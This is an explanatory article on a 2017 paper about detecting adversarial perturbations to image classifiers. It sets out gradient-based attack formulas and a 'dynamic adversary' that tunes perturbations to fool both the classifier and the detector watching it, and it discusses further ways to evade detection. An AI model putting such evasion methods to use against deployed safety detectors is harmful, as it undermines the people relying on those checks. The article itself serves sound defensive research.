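# "On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations" (Metzen, Genewein, Fischer and Bischoff, ICLR 2017)

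## Adversarial perturbations and the attacks the paper used

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) is a machine-learning paper by Jan Hendrik Metzen, Tim Genewein, Volker Fischer and Bastian Bischoff of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Metzen and his colleagues attached a small second network, which they called a detector, to an image classifier and trained the detector to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images.

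Metzen, Genewein, Fischer and Bischoff presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Toulon, France, held from 24 to 26 April 2017, according to *5th ICLR 2017*, a page in dblp, an online index of computer-science papers. Bosch had founded their research centre less than four months earlier, on 1 January 2017, according to the company's factsheet *Research on artificial intelligence*. Metzen stayed at Bosch until August 2024, working largely on the robustness of computer vision, and then moved to the company Aleph Alpha to work on training language models.

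### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". In CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the paper's main experiments, each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, using adjustable numbers called weights, and ends with one probability for each possible class. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

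Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a cost function, a number that measures how wrong the network is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy cost. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines this cost for a single picture as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The cost is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

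To lower the loss, which measures the classifier's error, the training software computes a gradient that lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each colour value in the picture rose a little. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses this second gradient to change the picture in a direction that raises the loss.

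Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed how small the changes to an image can be. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. They also found that examples made for one network often fooled another, even one trained on a separate set of pictures, so an attacker may not need a copy of the network under attack.

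In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an argument about linear models to explain why such small changes can be enough. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score $w^{\top}x$ whose sign decides the class. If an attacker moves every input number by the same small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the score. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input number still changes by only ε.

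The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that turning a score into its negative requires moving each input by exactly $2|w^{\top}x| / \lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. For a CIFAR-10 picture with a score of 5 and 3,072 weights that all have size 0.01, the sum is 30.72, so the attacker has to move each value by about 0.33, which is less than the smallest step a digital image can record. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 1 would typically shift this score by only about 0.6, because its effects mostly cancel, compared with 30.7 for a deliberate change of the same size.

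Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the argument to carry over. That claim has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along straight lines from an ordinary picture to its adversarial version, and found significant non-linear behaviour even over these short distances. There was more of it in the adversarial direction than in a random one, the reverse of what the linear account predicts. The dispute concerns only the explanation. The attacks derived from the linear argument do work, which is all the Bosch experiments required.

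### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker with no limits could swap one picture for another, so experiments cap the change at ε (epsilon), which the paper gives on a scale of 0 to 255 per colour channel. The paper measures the distance between two pictures in two ways, and the meaning of ε depends on which is used. The ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

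Suppose an image consists of four numbers: 100, 150, 200 and 50. Changing them to 101, 149, 201 and 49 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2, the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Changing only the first number, to 102, gives a distance of 2 on both measures. An ℓ∞ limit of 1 permits only the first change, while an ℓ2 limit of 2 permits either. An attacker under an ℓ2 limit can therefore concentrate the change where it does the most damage.

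On CIFAR-10, Metzen et al. set ε to 1, 2, 3 or 4 for attacks measured by ℓ∞ distance, and to 20, 40, 60 or 80 for those measured by ℓ2. The ℓ2 limits allow much smaller changes to each value than their size suggests. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 1 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 55, so a limit of 20 allows a change of about 0.36 per value if spread evenly, and a limit of 80 allows about 1.4. Metzen et al. reported that people could see no difference at any of these settings. Neither distance perfectly matches human perception, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged the same limitation in their own distance measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

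### The fast, iterative and DeepFool attacks

The simplest attack in the experiments is the fast method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced as the "fast gradient sign method":

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y_{true}$ its correct class, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ its gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative and discards its size. With ε = 2, a colour value of 120 with a positive gradient becomes 122, and a value of 37 with a negative gradient becomes 35. The attack requires one gradient calculation.

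The fast method is crude, but it caused many errors in the networks of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a network that read handwritten digits, which then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. They allowed a change of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 64 on the scale of 0 to 255, which is far more than Metzen and colleagues allowed. Digits stay legible after such a large change because nearly all their pixels are either ink or blank paper. Much smaller changes are enough for photographs. Kurakin and colleagues ran the fast method on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it halved the accuracy of Google's Inception v3 classifier at an ε of 2. Raising ε as far as 32 made little further difference.

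The weakness of the fast method is that it trusts a single gradient over the whole distance, and the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. This is the basic iterative method:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{n+1}^{adv} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_n^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_n^{adv}, y_{true})\big)\big\}$$

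The step size is α, which Kurakin and colleagues set to 1. Clipping keeps each colour value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. If a value started at 120 and ε is 2, a third upward step would take it to 123, and clipping returns it to 122. Metzen and colleagues ran 10 iterations. With steps of 1 and an ε of at most 4, that leaves plenty of steps to correct the direction after the perturbation reaches its limit.

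They also ran an ℓ2 form of the attack. It keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and scales the whole gradient to a fixed length, so that values with more influence on the cost move further:

$$x_{n+1}^{adv} = \operatorname{Project}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_n^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n^{adv}, y_{true})}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_n^{adv}, y_{true})\rVert_2}\right\}$$

The ℓ2 attack uses projection instead of clipping to keep the perturbation within ε. If the total change has an ℓ2 length of 50 and ε is 40, projection multiplies every part of the change by 0.8. On CIFAR-10, Metzen et al. set the step size α to 20. At the smallest ε, also 20, the first step already reaches the limit, and the remaining nine turn the perturbation in a more damaging direction.

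*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) tries to find the smallest change that alters a label, instead of using a change of fixed size. For a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes is flat, so the shortest way across is a straight line at right angles to it. For a neural network, DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current picture, finds the nearest class boundary, and moves the picture just far enough to reach it. It repeats this from the new position until the real classifier changes its answer. It also enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure that the picture ends up past the boundary.

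DeepFool can miss the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but it comes much closer than the fast method. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average DeepFool perturbation had an ℓ2 norm 2.3% as large as the image's, compared with 12% for the fast method. DeepFool was slower, taking about 1.1 seconds per image instead of 0.18. Metzen et al. used both an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ version. DeepFool's perturbations are hard to detect because it stops almost as soon as the label changes, which keeps them small.

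All these attacks assume that the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients. None of them takes a detector into account. They also assume that the attacker can feed exact pixel values to the network, though an attack can succeed without this. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle, and the classifier still got a large fraction of the photographs wrong.

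### Defences in 2016 and the turn to detection

Researchers had mostly tried to make the classifier harder to fool. The most direct way is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted ordinary digits and fast-method versions equally in the training loss, regenerating the fast-method versions as the network changed. The error rate on fast-method examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This was progress, but against a weak attack, and the trained network's confidence in its mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%.

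In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) added random noise to each training picture and penalised the network whenever its output for the noisy copy differed from its output for the original. They were concerned with everyday damage and tested their networks on compressed, resized and cropped pictures. Training with random noise may not prepare a network for deliberate attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on randomly altered pictures, using a simpler procedure than stability training, and the networks still misclassified at least 86% of the fast-method examples.

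Defensive distillation had the most impressive reported results. The method trains one network with smoothed output probabilities, then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. The second network is much less sensitive to small changes in its input, so its gradients are smaller and less useful to an attacker. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Less than a year later, in August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that found an adversarial example for every picture they tried on distilled networks.

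Metzen and colleagues took on a different task, which they described as orthogonal to the earlier work. A detector only has to flag an adversarial input, not recover the right label, and the rest of the system can then use a fallback. A face-recognition system could have a member of staff check the person's identity, and a semi-autonomous car could hand control back to the driver. The benefit depends on having such a fallback, so a machine that must act immediately and without human help gains much less from a warning.

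Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, a report for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on the conference in Toulon, wrote that the detector "works quite well" and listed it among the encouraging news on defence. Her overall impression was that attacks were still ahead, with defences starting to catch up.

Metzen et al. did not test their detector against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that fools a network. This gap was already visible when the paper came out, because they cited the attack as having no known effective countermeasure, and Carlini and Wagner had asked designers of new defences to test those defences against this kind of attack before relying on them. The reported detection rates therefore apply only to the fast, iterative and DeepFool attacks and to variants of these.

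## The detector network and its measured detection rates

The detector branches off the image classifier at one of its inner layers. Its input is the classifier's activations at that layer, which are the numbers computed from the picture so far. Its output, $p_{adv}$, is the estimated probability that the picture is adversarial. The classifier still runs to its own output, so the system produces both a label and $p_{adv}$ for every picture.

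### Building and training the detector

Metzen and colleagues first trained the classifier on unaltered pictures. For CIFAR-10 they used a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), a common design in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. They trained it on 45,000 pictures for 100 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on another 5,000. This classifier labelled 91.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly.

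Metzen et al. then used one attack to make an adversarial version of every training picture. They labeled the originals 0 and the adversarial versions 1, and combined them into a training set of 90,000 pictures.

Metzen et al. froze the classifier's weights before training the detector. The detector could therefore learn from the classifier's activations without changing them, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 91.3%. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so it doesn't guarantee that this accuracy will stay the same. However, a detector will sometimes flag an ordinary picture.

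The detector's training minimised the cross-entropy between its output and the labels:

$$J_{det} = -\,y\log p_{adv} - (1-y)\log(1-p_{adv})$$

Here $y$ is the picture's label. Training lasted 20 passes through the data. All the training examples came from a static adversary, an attacker who uses the classifier's gradients but not the detector's.

The CIFAR-10 detector has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a grid of activations. In Metzen and colleagues' diagram, each of the first two is followed by a pooling layer, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The detector finally averages over the remaining grid.

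Metzen and colleagues tried five attachment points, AD(0) to AD(4), numbered from the classifier's input towards its output. The classifier progressively shrinks the grid, so the detector at AD(3) needs only one pooling layer and the one at AD(4) needs none. AD(2) gave the best results for the fast and iterative attacks. They attribute this to its position in the middle of the network, where the classifier has already extracted some abstract features but still has the full 32 × 32 grid, in which a faint pattern spread over the pixels can survive.

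AD(4) worked best for DeepFool, but "On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations" does not explain why. A plausible reason is that DeepFool stops just past a class boundary. Activations close to the output mostly carry evidence about the class, so an image almost exactly between two classes may produce unusual activations there even if its pixels have changed very little.

### What detectability measures

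Metzen and colleagues reported their results as detectability, which is the detector's accuracy on a mix of original and adversarial pictures. They made one adversarial version of every test picture, shuffled the originals and the adversarial versions together, and had the detector judge each picture separately. Because the two halves are equal in size, detectability is the average of two rates:

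$$\text{detectability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{true positive rate} + 1 - \text{false positive rate}\big)$$

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it wrongly flags. Chance accuracy is 0.5. An attack that leaves every image unchanged gives exactly this accuracy, because the detector must give the same answer for the original and the identical "adversarial" copy, and so classifies one of them correctly.

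A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the detector's errors are missed attacks and how many are false alarms. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the mixed set contains 20,000, and a detectability of 80% means 4,000 errors. That score could come from a detector that misses 40% of attacks and raises no false alarms, one that catches every attack but flags 40% of ordinary pictures, or anything in between.

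The difference is large in practice, because real inputs are rarely half adversarial. Suppose that 10 pictures in 10,000 are adversarial and that the detector makes both kinds of error 20% of the time. It would catch 8 of the 10 attacks and raise about 2,000 false alarms. An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher value of $p_{adv}$, but the detector would then miss more attacks, and accuracy alone does not show the size of either effect. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) includes curves of this trade-off for a rival detector, whereas Metzen and colleagues reported only accuracies.

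The paper's static tests counted every altered picture, including those the classifier still labelled correctly, so the detector got credit for flagging attacks that had failed.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%, although the changes were too small for people to see. Carlini and Wagner later rebuilt the detector for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and confirmed that it caught simple attacks with 99% probability. They then tried a stronger attack.

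The two thresholds reflect a trade-off for the attacker. Raising ε usually fools the classifier on more pictures, but it also makes the change easier to detect. The fast method was the weakest attack because its examples were comparatively easy to detect for how often they fooled the classifier. DeepFool was the strongest, and the iterative method was in between. Attacks measured by ℓ2 distance were slightly stronger than those measured by ℓ∞ distance.

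CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so Metzen and colleagues repeated the static experiments on larger photographs with a different kind of classifier. They drew ten classes at random from ImageNet, including palace, bee, modem and Persian cat. Using only ten classes reduced computation and made it unlikely that two would be nearly alike, which would have made attacks too easy. The classifier was VGG16, a widely used pretrained network, restricted to these ten classes. They attached the detector after its fourth pooling layer and trained it for 500 passes through 10,000 pictures and their adversarial versions.

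The attacks in this experiment had higher limits of 2, 4 or 6 for ℓ∞ distance and 400, 800 or 1,200 for ℓ2 distance. The ℓ2 limits are much larger than the CIFAR-10 ones, but the changes are spread over more values, since VGG16 normally takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly, a distance of 400 changes each value by only about 1, and a distance of 1,200 changes it by about 3. DeepFool's change to any value was capped at 6, because without this cap it sometimes made changes that people could plainly see.

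Detectability was 85% or more in every case except the iterative ℓ2 attack at ε = 400, where a detector trained on those examples did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack at ε = 1,200 recognised the ε = 400 examples with 78% accuracy, so the perturbation was not too faint to detect. Metzen and colleagues suggested that the optimiser had become stuck in a poor solution, and that a different attachment point, structure or training setting might do better. They had not tuned the ImageNet detector's design.

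The ImageNet test set has only 500 pictures, or 1,000 with the adversarial versions. At 85% accuracy, the sampling error is roughly two percentage points either way, compared with about half a point for CIFAR-10. Small differences between the ImageNet figures could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 50% and 78% is far too large for that.

### Transfer to other attacks and other values of ε

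The results so far come from testing each detector on the same attack, at the same strength, as in its training. A real attacker may use a different attack or strength, so Metzen and colleagues also tested each detector on attacks and values of ε that it was not trained on.

Detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well on the same attack at a larger ε, but those trained at a large ε worked poorly at a smaller one. This held on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the 78% result above shows that a detector trained at a large ε can keep some of its accuracy. The asymmetry makes sense if the detector learns a threshold for how strong a pattern must be to count as adversarial, because training on faint patterns would set that threshold low enough to catch strong ones too. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a similar detector from another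 group also had particular trouble when the test ε was smaller than the training ε. A defender should therefore train on the smallest perturbations that still fool the classifier, provided that training succeeds at that strength.

Transfer between attacks is less consistent. Each row of the table gives one detector's accuracies on ImageNet, with ε set to 2 for the iterative ℓ∞ attack and 800 for the iterative ℓ2 attack.

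| Attack used in training | Tested on fast | Tested on iterative ℓ∞ | Tested on iterative ℓ2 | Tested on DeepFool ℓ2 | Tested on DeepFool ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative ℓ2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool ℓ2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool ℓ∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

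The detector trained on the fast method scored between 0.61 and 0.89, while the one trained on DeepFool ℓ∞ scored between 0.81 and 0.91 and matched the fast-method detector on the fast method. Since an attacker can pick whichever attack works best, each detector's lowest score matters most. By that measure, the two DeepFool detectors (0.81) did much better than the other three (0.61 to 0.66).

On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to the other attacks, while detectors trained on the iterative attacks transferred relatively well to DeepFool. Detectors also transferred well between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ forms of the same attack. On ImageNet, by contrast, the detector trained on the iterative ℓ2 attack scored only 0.61 on the ℓ∞ form.

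Metzen and colleagues concluded from the ImageNet results that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. The DeepFool results on CIFAR-10 do not fit the stronger-to-weaker pattern, and they did not explain why. The attachment point may have contributed. On CIFAR-10 they attached the DeepFool detectors at AD(4) and the others at AD(2), which worked best for detecting the fast and iterative attacks, while on ImageNet they attached every detector at the same depth. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the training attack from the effect of the attachment point.

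Lu and colleagues compared their own detector, SafetyNet, with the Bosch detector on CIFAR-10, also using a 32-layer ResNet. SafetyNet reduces each activation to a coarse code, which in the simplest version records only whether the activation is above a threshold, and compares the resulting pattern with stored examples. The two detectors performed similarly when trained and tested on the same attack, but SafetyNet held up better when both were trained on an ℓ∞ attack and tested on others. Lu and colleagues thought the coarse codes kept SafetyNet from relying on subtle but irrelevant details. They were promoting their own method, but Metzen and colleagues had already reported the same weakness in the Bosch detector.

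Later detectors have transferred much better to attacks they were not trained on. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained only on the fast method averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. It was weaker on TIPIM, a less similar attack, with a macro-F1 score of 84.39% (a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms). In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained on projected gradient descent, a close relative of the basic iterative method, stayed accurate on several new attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Both papers used different models and data from the 2017 experiments, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the results make it unlikely that poor transfer is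 inherent to trained detectors.

### Why such small changes are detectable

It is surprising that a small network can detect changes people cannot see, even in images it was not trained on. Metzen and colleagues based their explanation on the geometry of image data. Most combinations of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image look like television static. The combinations that look like cats or trucks take up a very small part of the space of possible images, often pictured as a thin, curved sheet called the data manifold.

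Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes lies close to this sheet and nearly parallel to it. As a two-dimensional example, suppose that all ordinary pictures lie along a horizontal line, with one class centred at −1 and the other at +1, and that the boundary crosses the line at 0. If the boundary is at right angles to the line, a picture at +1 has to move a distance of 1 to change class, which takes it halfway to the centre of the other class. If the boundary is tilted so that it makes an angle of only 5° with the line, it still crosses at 0, so every ordinary picture keeps its label. But the picture at +1 is then only sin 5°, or about 0.09, from the boundary, and the shortest path across leads almost straight off the line.

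Tanay and Griffin proved that, for linear classifiers, this tilt can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without reducing accuracy, if the boundary tilts in a direction in which the data hardly vary. In their experiments, the amount of tilt depended on regularisation, which is used in training to stop a model fitting accidents of the training data. Weak regularisation produced strong adversarial examples, so they regarded the strongest ones as a symptom of overfitting. Metzen and colleagues noted that nobody knew how to apply the remedy to neural networks.

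Tanay and Griffin offered this account in place of Goodfellow's linear explanation. In one of their counterexamples, the left half of each picture was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier separated the classes perfectly, and the only way to change its answer was to turn the right half visibly grey. The pictures had 10,000 pixels, so a large number of input dimensions was not enough by itself to produce adversarial examples.

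If the tilting account is right, a detector only needs to recognise small steps off the data manifold towards a nearby class boundary, not every possible departure from it. Metzen and colleagues added that a small detector could learn these steps from examples only if they are regular, meaning that an attack pushes different pictures in related directions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found single patterns that fool a network on a large fraction of ImageNet pictures, which hints at such regularity. But they had also found many such patterns with little in common, so an attack that tailors its change to each picture might still push different pictures in unrelated directions.

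The detection rates are good evidence for regularity. The detectors worked on test pictures not used in training, which would be impossible if the perturbations had nothing in common. The evidence for the geometric part is much weaker, because Metzen and colleagues did not measure how far the adversarial examples lay from the data manifold or how the class boundaries tilted. A detector could score just as well by learning patterns specific to one attack. The fast method, for instance, changes nearly every colour value by exactly ε, which leaves a pattern not found in ordinary photographs. In the transfer tests, the drop from 0.89 to 0.61 for the detector trained on the fast method suggests that much of what it learned was specific to that attack, but the broad success of the DeepFool detectors on ImageNet suggests that different attacks also share some patterns.

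Later work has supported, with qualifications, the idea that adversarial examples leave the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists two earlier papers that reached this conclusion, though from synthetic data and small, simple datasets, and points out that Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only the linear case. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that process images and text together. They found that attacks push an image's internal representation away from those of ordinary images, and used that distance to build a working detector. Their argument depends on how unevenly these models spread their representations. This unevenness was weaker in the ordinary image classifier they used for comparison, so the argument does not transfer directly to the Bosch networks.

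An attack does not have to leave the manifold, however. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that examples built to stay approximately on the manifold fooled networks more often than examples off it. The examples are only approximately on the manifold because nobody can locate it exactly. A detector that looked only for departures from the manifold could miss such attacks.

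In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the class boundary nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and in an ordinarily trained network the image changes needed to reach the boundary were still hard to see after 50 directions. This contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, and it fits the view that boundaries run close to the data over a wide area.

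An attacker also has many different small changes to choose from for each picture. The regularity that the detector depends on therefore comes in large part from the attacks, which follow fixed rules and tend to make similar choices each time. Metzen and colleagues suspected that a detector's ability to handle several attacks depends mainly on whether those attacks choose consistently among the possible perturbations, and they proposed adding randomness to future attacks to make them harder to detect.

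## Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks described so far ignored the detector. Many small changes to an input can fool the classifier, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can search for one that fools the detector too. Metzen and colleagues built such an attack, which they called a dynamic adversary, and trained a detector to resist it.

### The dynamic adversary

A dynamic adversary has the weights of both the classifier and the detector, so it can compute the gradients of both. Metzen and colleagues treated this as the worst case and noted that it requires more access than an attack on the classifier alone. Many systems have to show the classifier's predictions to users, who may be attackers, but the detector's output normally stays inside the system.

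An attacker may be able to infer that output even if it is kept internal. If a face-recognition system calls a member of staff when the detector raises an alarm, the person in front of the camera can tell that it did. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, mention attacks that use a system's decisions, without gradients or weights. An attacker who knows the training procedure could also train a similar detector and attack that one. In principle, a detector that withstands an attacker with full access should also withstand these weaker attackers, which is a good reason to test against an attacker with full access.

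The static iterative attack raises the classifier's cost, $J_{cls}$. The dynamic adversary tries to raise a weighted mix of two costs:

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{cls}(x, y_{true}) + \sigma\,J_{det}(x, 1)$$

The second term is the detector's loss when the correct answer is "adversarial", which equals $-\log p_{adv}$. It grows as $p_{adv}$ falls, so raising it makes the picture look ordinary to the detector. The weight σ (sigma) ranges from 0, where the attack targets only the classifier, to 1, where it targets only the detector.

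Metzen and colleagues put this mix into the iterative ℓ∞ attack:

$$x_{n+1}^{adv} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_n^{adv} + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_{cls}(x_n^{adv}, y_{true})) + \sigma\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_{det}(x_n^{adv}, 1))\big]\Big\}$$

The formula takes the sign of each network's gradient before applying the weights. Each network therefore contributes +1 or −1 for every colour value, and neither outweighs the other just because its gradient is larger.

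With σ = 0.3 and the paper's step size, α = 0.25, a red value of 120 rises by 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.25, to 120.25, if both gradients are positive. If the classifier's gradient is positive and the detector's is negative, the value still moves in the classifier's direction, but only by 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1, to 120.1. At σ = 0.5 conflicting signs cancel, so the attack makes only changes that help fool both the classifier and the detector. Above 0.5, when the signs conflict, the value moves in the detector's direction.

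The experiments used a limit of ε = 1. If the signs stay the same from step to step, a value reaches this limit in four steps when its signs for the two networks match. When they are opposite, it takes ten steps at σ = 0.3 and twenty at σ = 0.4. Most of the attack's early change is therefore to values where it helps against both networks.

Metzen and colleagues found that the small step was essential but did not explain why. The basic iterative method used a step of 1. Here, a step that large would immediately move every value on which the two aims agree to the limit, leaving little room to balance them.

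One weakness of the attack is that σ stays fixed throughout. After the classifier mislabels the image, part of each step still goes toward making the classification more wrong, when the whole step could go toward fooling the detector. Carlini and Wagner later attacked a different detector in two stages, first changing the label and then adjusting the image until the detector accepted it. They also warned in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that attacking with the most obvious cost function often makes a defence look more robust than it is.

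### Dynamic adversary training

The static detector learned from a fixed set of 90,000 pictures. A fixed set can't represent a dynamic adversary, because the adversary's examples depend on the detector's gradient, which changes during training. Metzen and colleagues therefore generated new adversarial examples for every mini-batch, the small group of pictures used for one update of the weights. The adversary altered each picture with a probability of 0.5, so about half of each mini-batch stayed unaltered. Metzen and colleagues drew σ uniformly between 0 and 1, which exposed the detector to attackers who tried mostly to fool the classifier, mostly to fool the detector, or to fool both.

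The procedure extends the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues, who kept updating their adversarial examples to match the current classifier and compared this to learning to play a game against an opponent. Metzen and colleagues freeze the classifier's weights and train only the detector.

Training a detector against an adapting attack may never converge. If the detector learns to flag one pattern, the attack can switch to another. The detector then trains on the new pattern and may lose its ability to recognise the old one, which would make the old one effective again. Metzen and colleagues recognised this risk of oscillation and unlearning, which arises whenever σ is above 0. Goodfellow and colleagues had described a related limitation in their own method. The sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot anticipate how the attack will change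 in response to a change in the weights. The dynamic adversary uses the same function, and its detector likewise trains against the current attack without anticipating how it will change.

Metzen and colleagues reported that training converged stably without careful tuning. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar procedure, also with a probability of 0.5, and reports that the resulting detectors resisted dynamic attacks of the kind used in training.

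### Results on CIFAR-10

Metzen and colleagues ran the dynamic adversary against a static and a dynamic detector at eleven values of σ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the static detector performed close to chance, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 91.3% of the originals. At both settings, the attack still follows the classifier's direction wherever it conflicts with the detector's, which helps to explain how the attack could cause so many labelling errors while evading the detector.

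The dynamic detector stayed above 70% at every value of σ. Against this attack, then, the new training made a large difference.

The static experiments counted every altered picture when scoring the detector. But an adversary with σ close to 1 can get past the detector by leaving the picture unchanged. Under the static scoring, this would lower detectability to 0.5 and look like a success for the attacker, even though the classifier would still give the right label. In these experiments, Metzen and colleagues therefore measured the detector's accuracy only on ordinary pictures and on adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled.

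For this reason, the gap between this 70% and the 80% or 90% of the static experiments does not measure how much a better-informed attacker lowers the score. Discarding failed attacks could move the score either way, depending on whether they are easier or harder to spot than successful ones. The static figures also cover several attacks and values of ε, whereas this experiment used ε = 1, the smallest ℓ∞ limit, which left the faintest traces. Only the two detectors within this experiment can be soundly compared.

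Accuracy is also hard to interpret at high σ, where few attacks succeed, because Metzen and colleagues do not say whether they kept the numbers of ordinary and adversarial pictures equal after discarding the failed attacks. If they kept all 10,000 ordinary test pictures and only 500 attacks succeeded, a detector that labelled every picture ordinary would be right 95% of the time. Where more than 7,000 attacks succeed, the same detector would be right less than 59% of the time, so an accuracy above 70% is stronger evidence there that a detector works.

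An attacker with full access can also run the detector on their own examples first, try all eleven values of σ on each picture, and submit only a version that passes. The experiment did not measure this. If the detector's error rate is the same on ordinary and adversarial pictures, 70% accuracy means that it misses 3 attacks in 10 at a single value of σ. The share of pictures for which at least one value works could be considerably higher.

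The evidence for the dynamic detector comes from one dataset, one value of ε and one family of attack. The ImageNet experiments used only static adversaries. Static detectors trained at a small ε had worked reasonably well against larger ones, but Metzen and colleagues did not test whether this also held for dynamic detectors. They also did not try a dynamic version of DeepFool or of the ℓ2 attack. They wrote that safety and security applications would need detectors that reliably catch many kinds of attack at once. Carlini and Wagner later rebuilt a static detector, trained on examples prepared in advance, so their results do not show how well a dynamic detector would work against other attacks.

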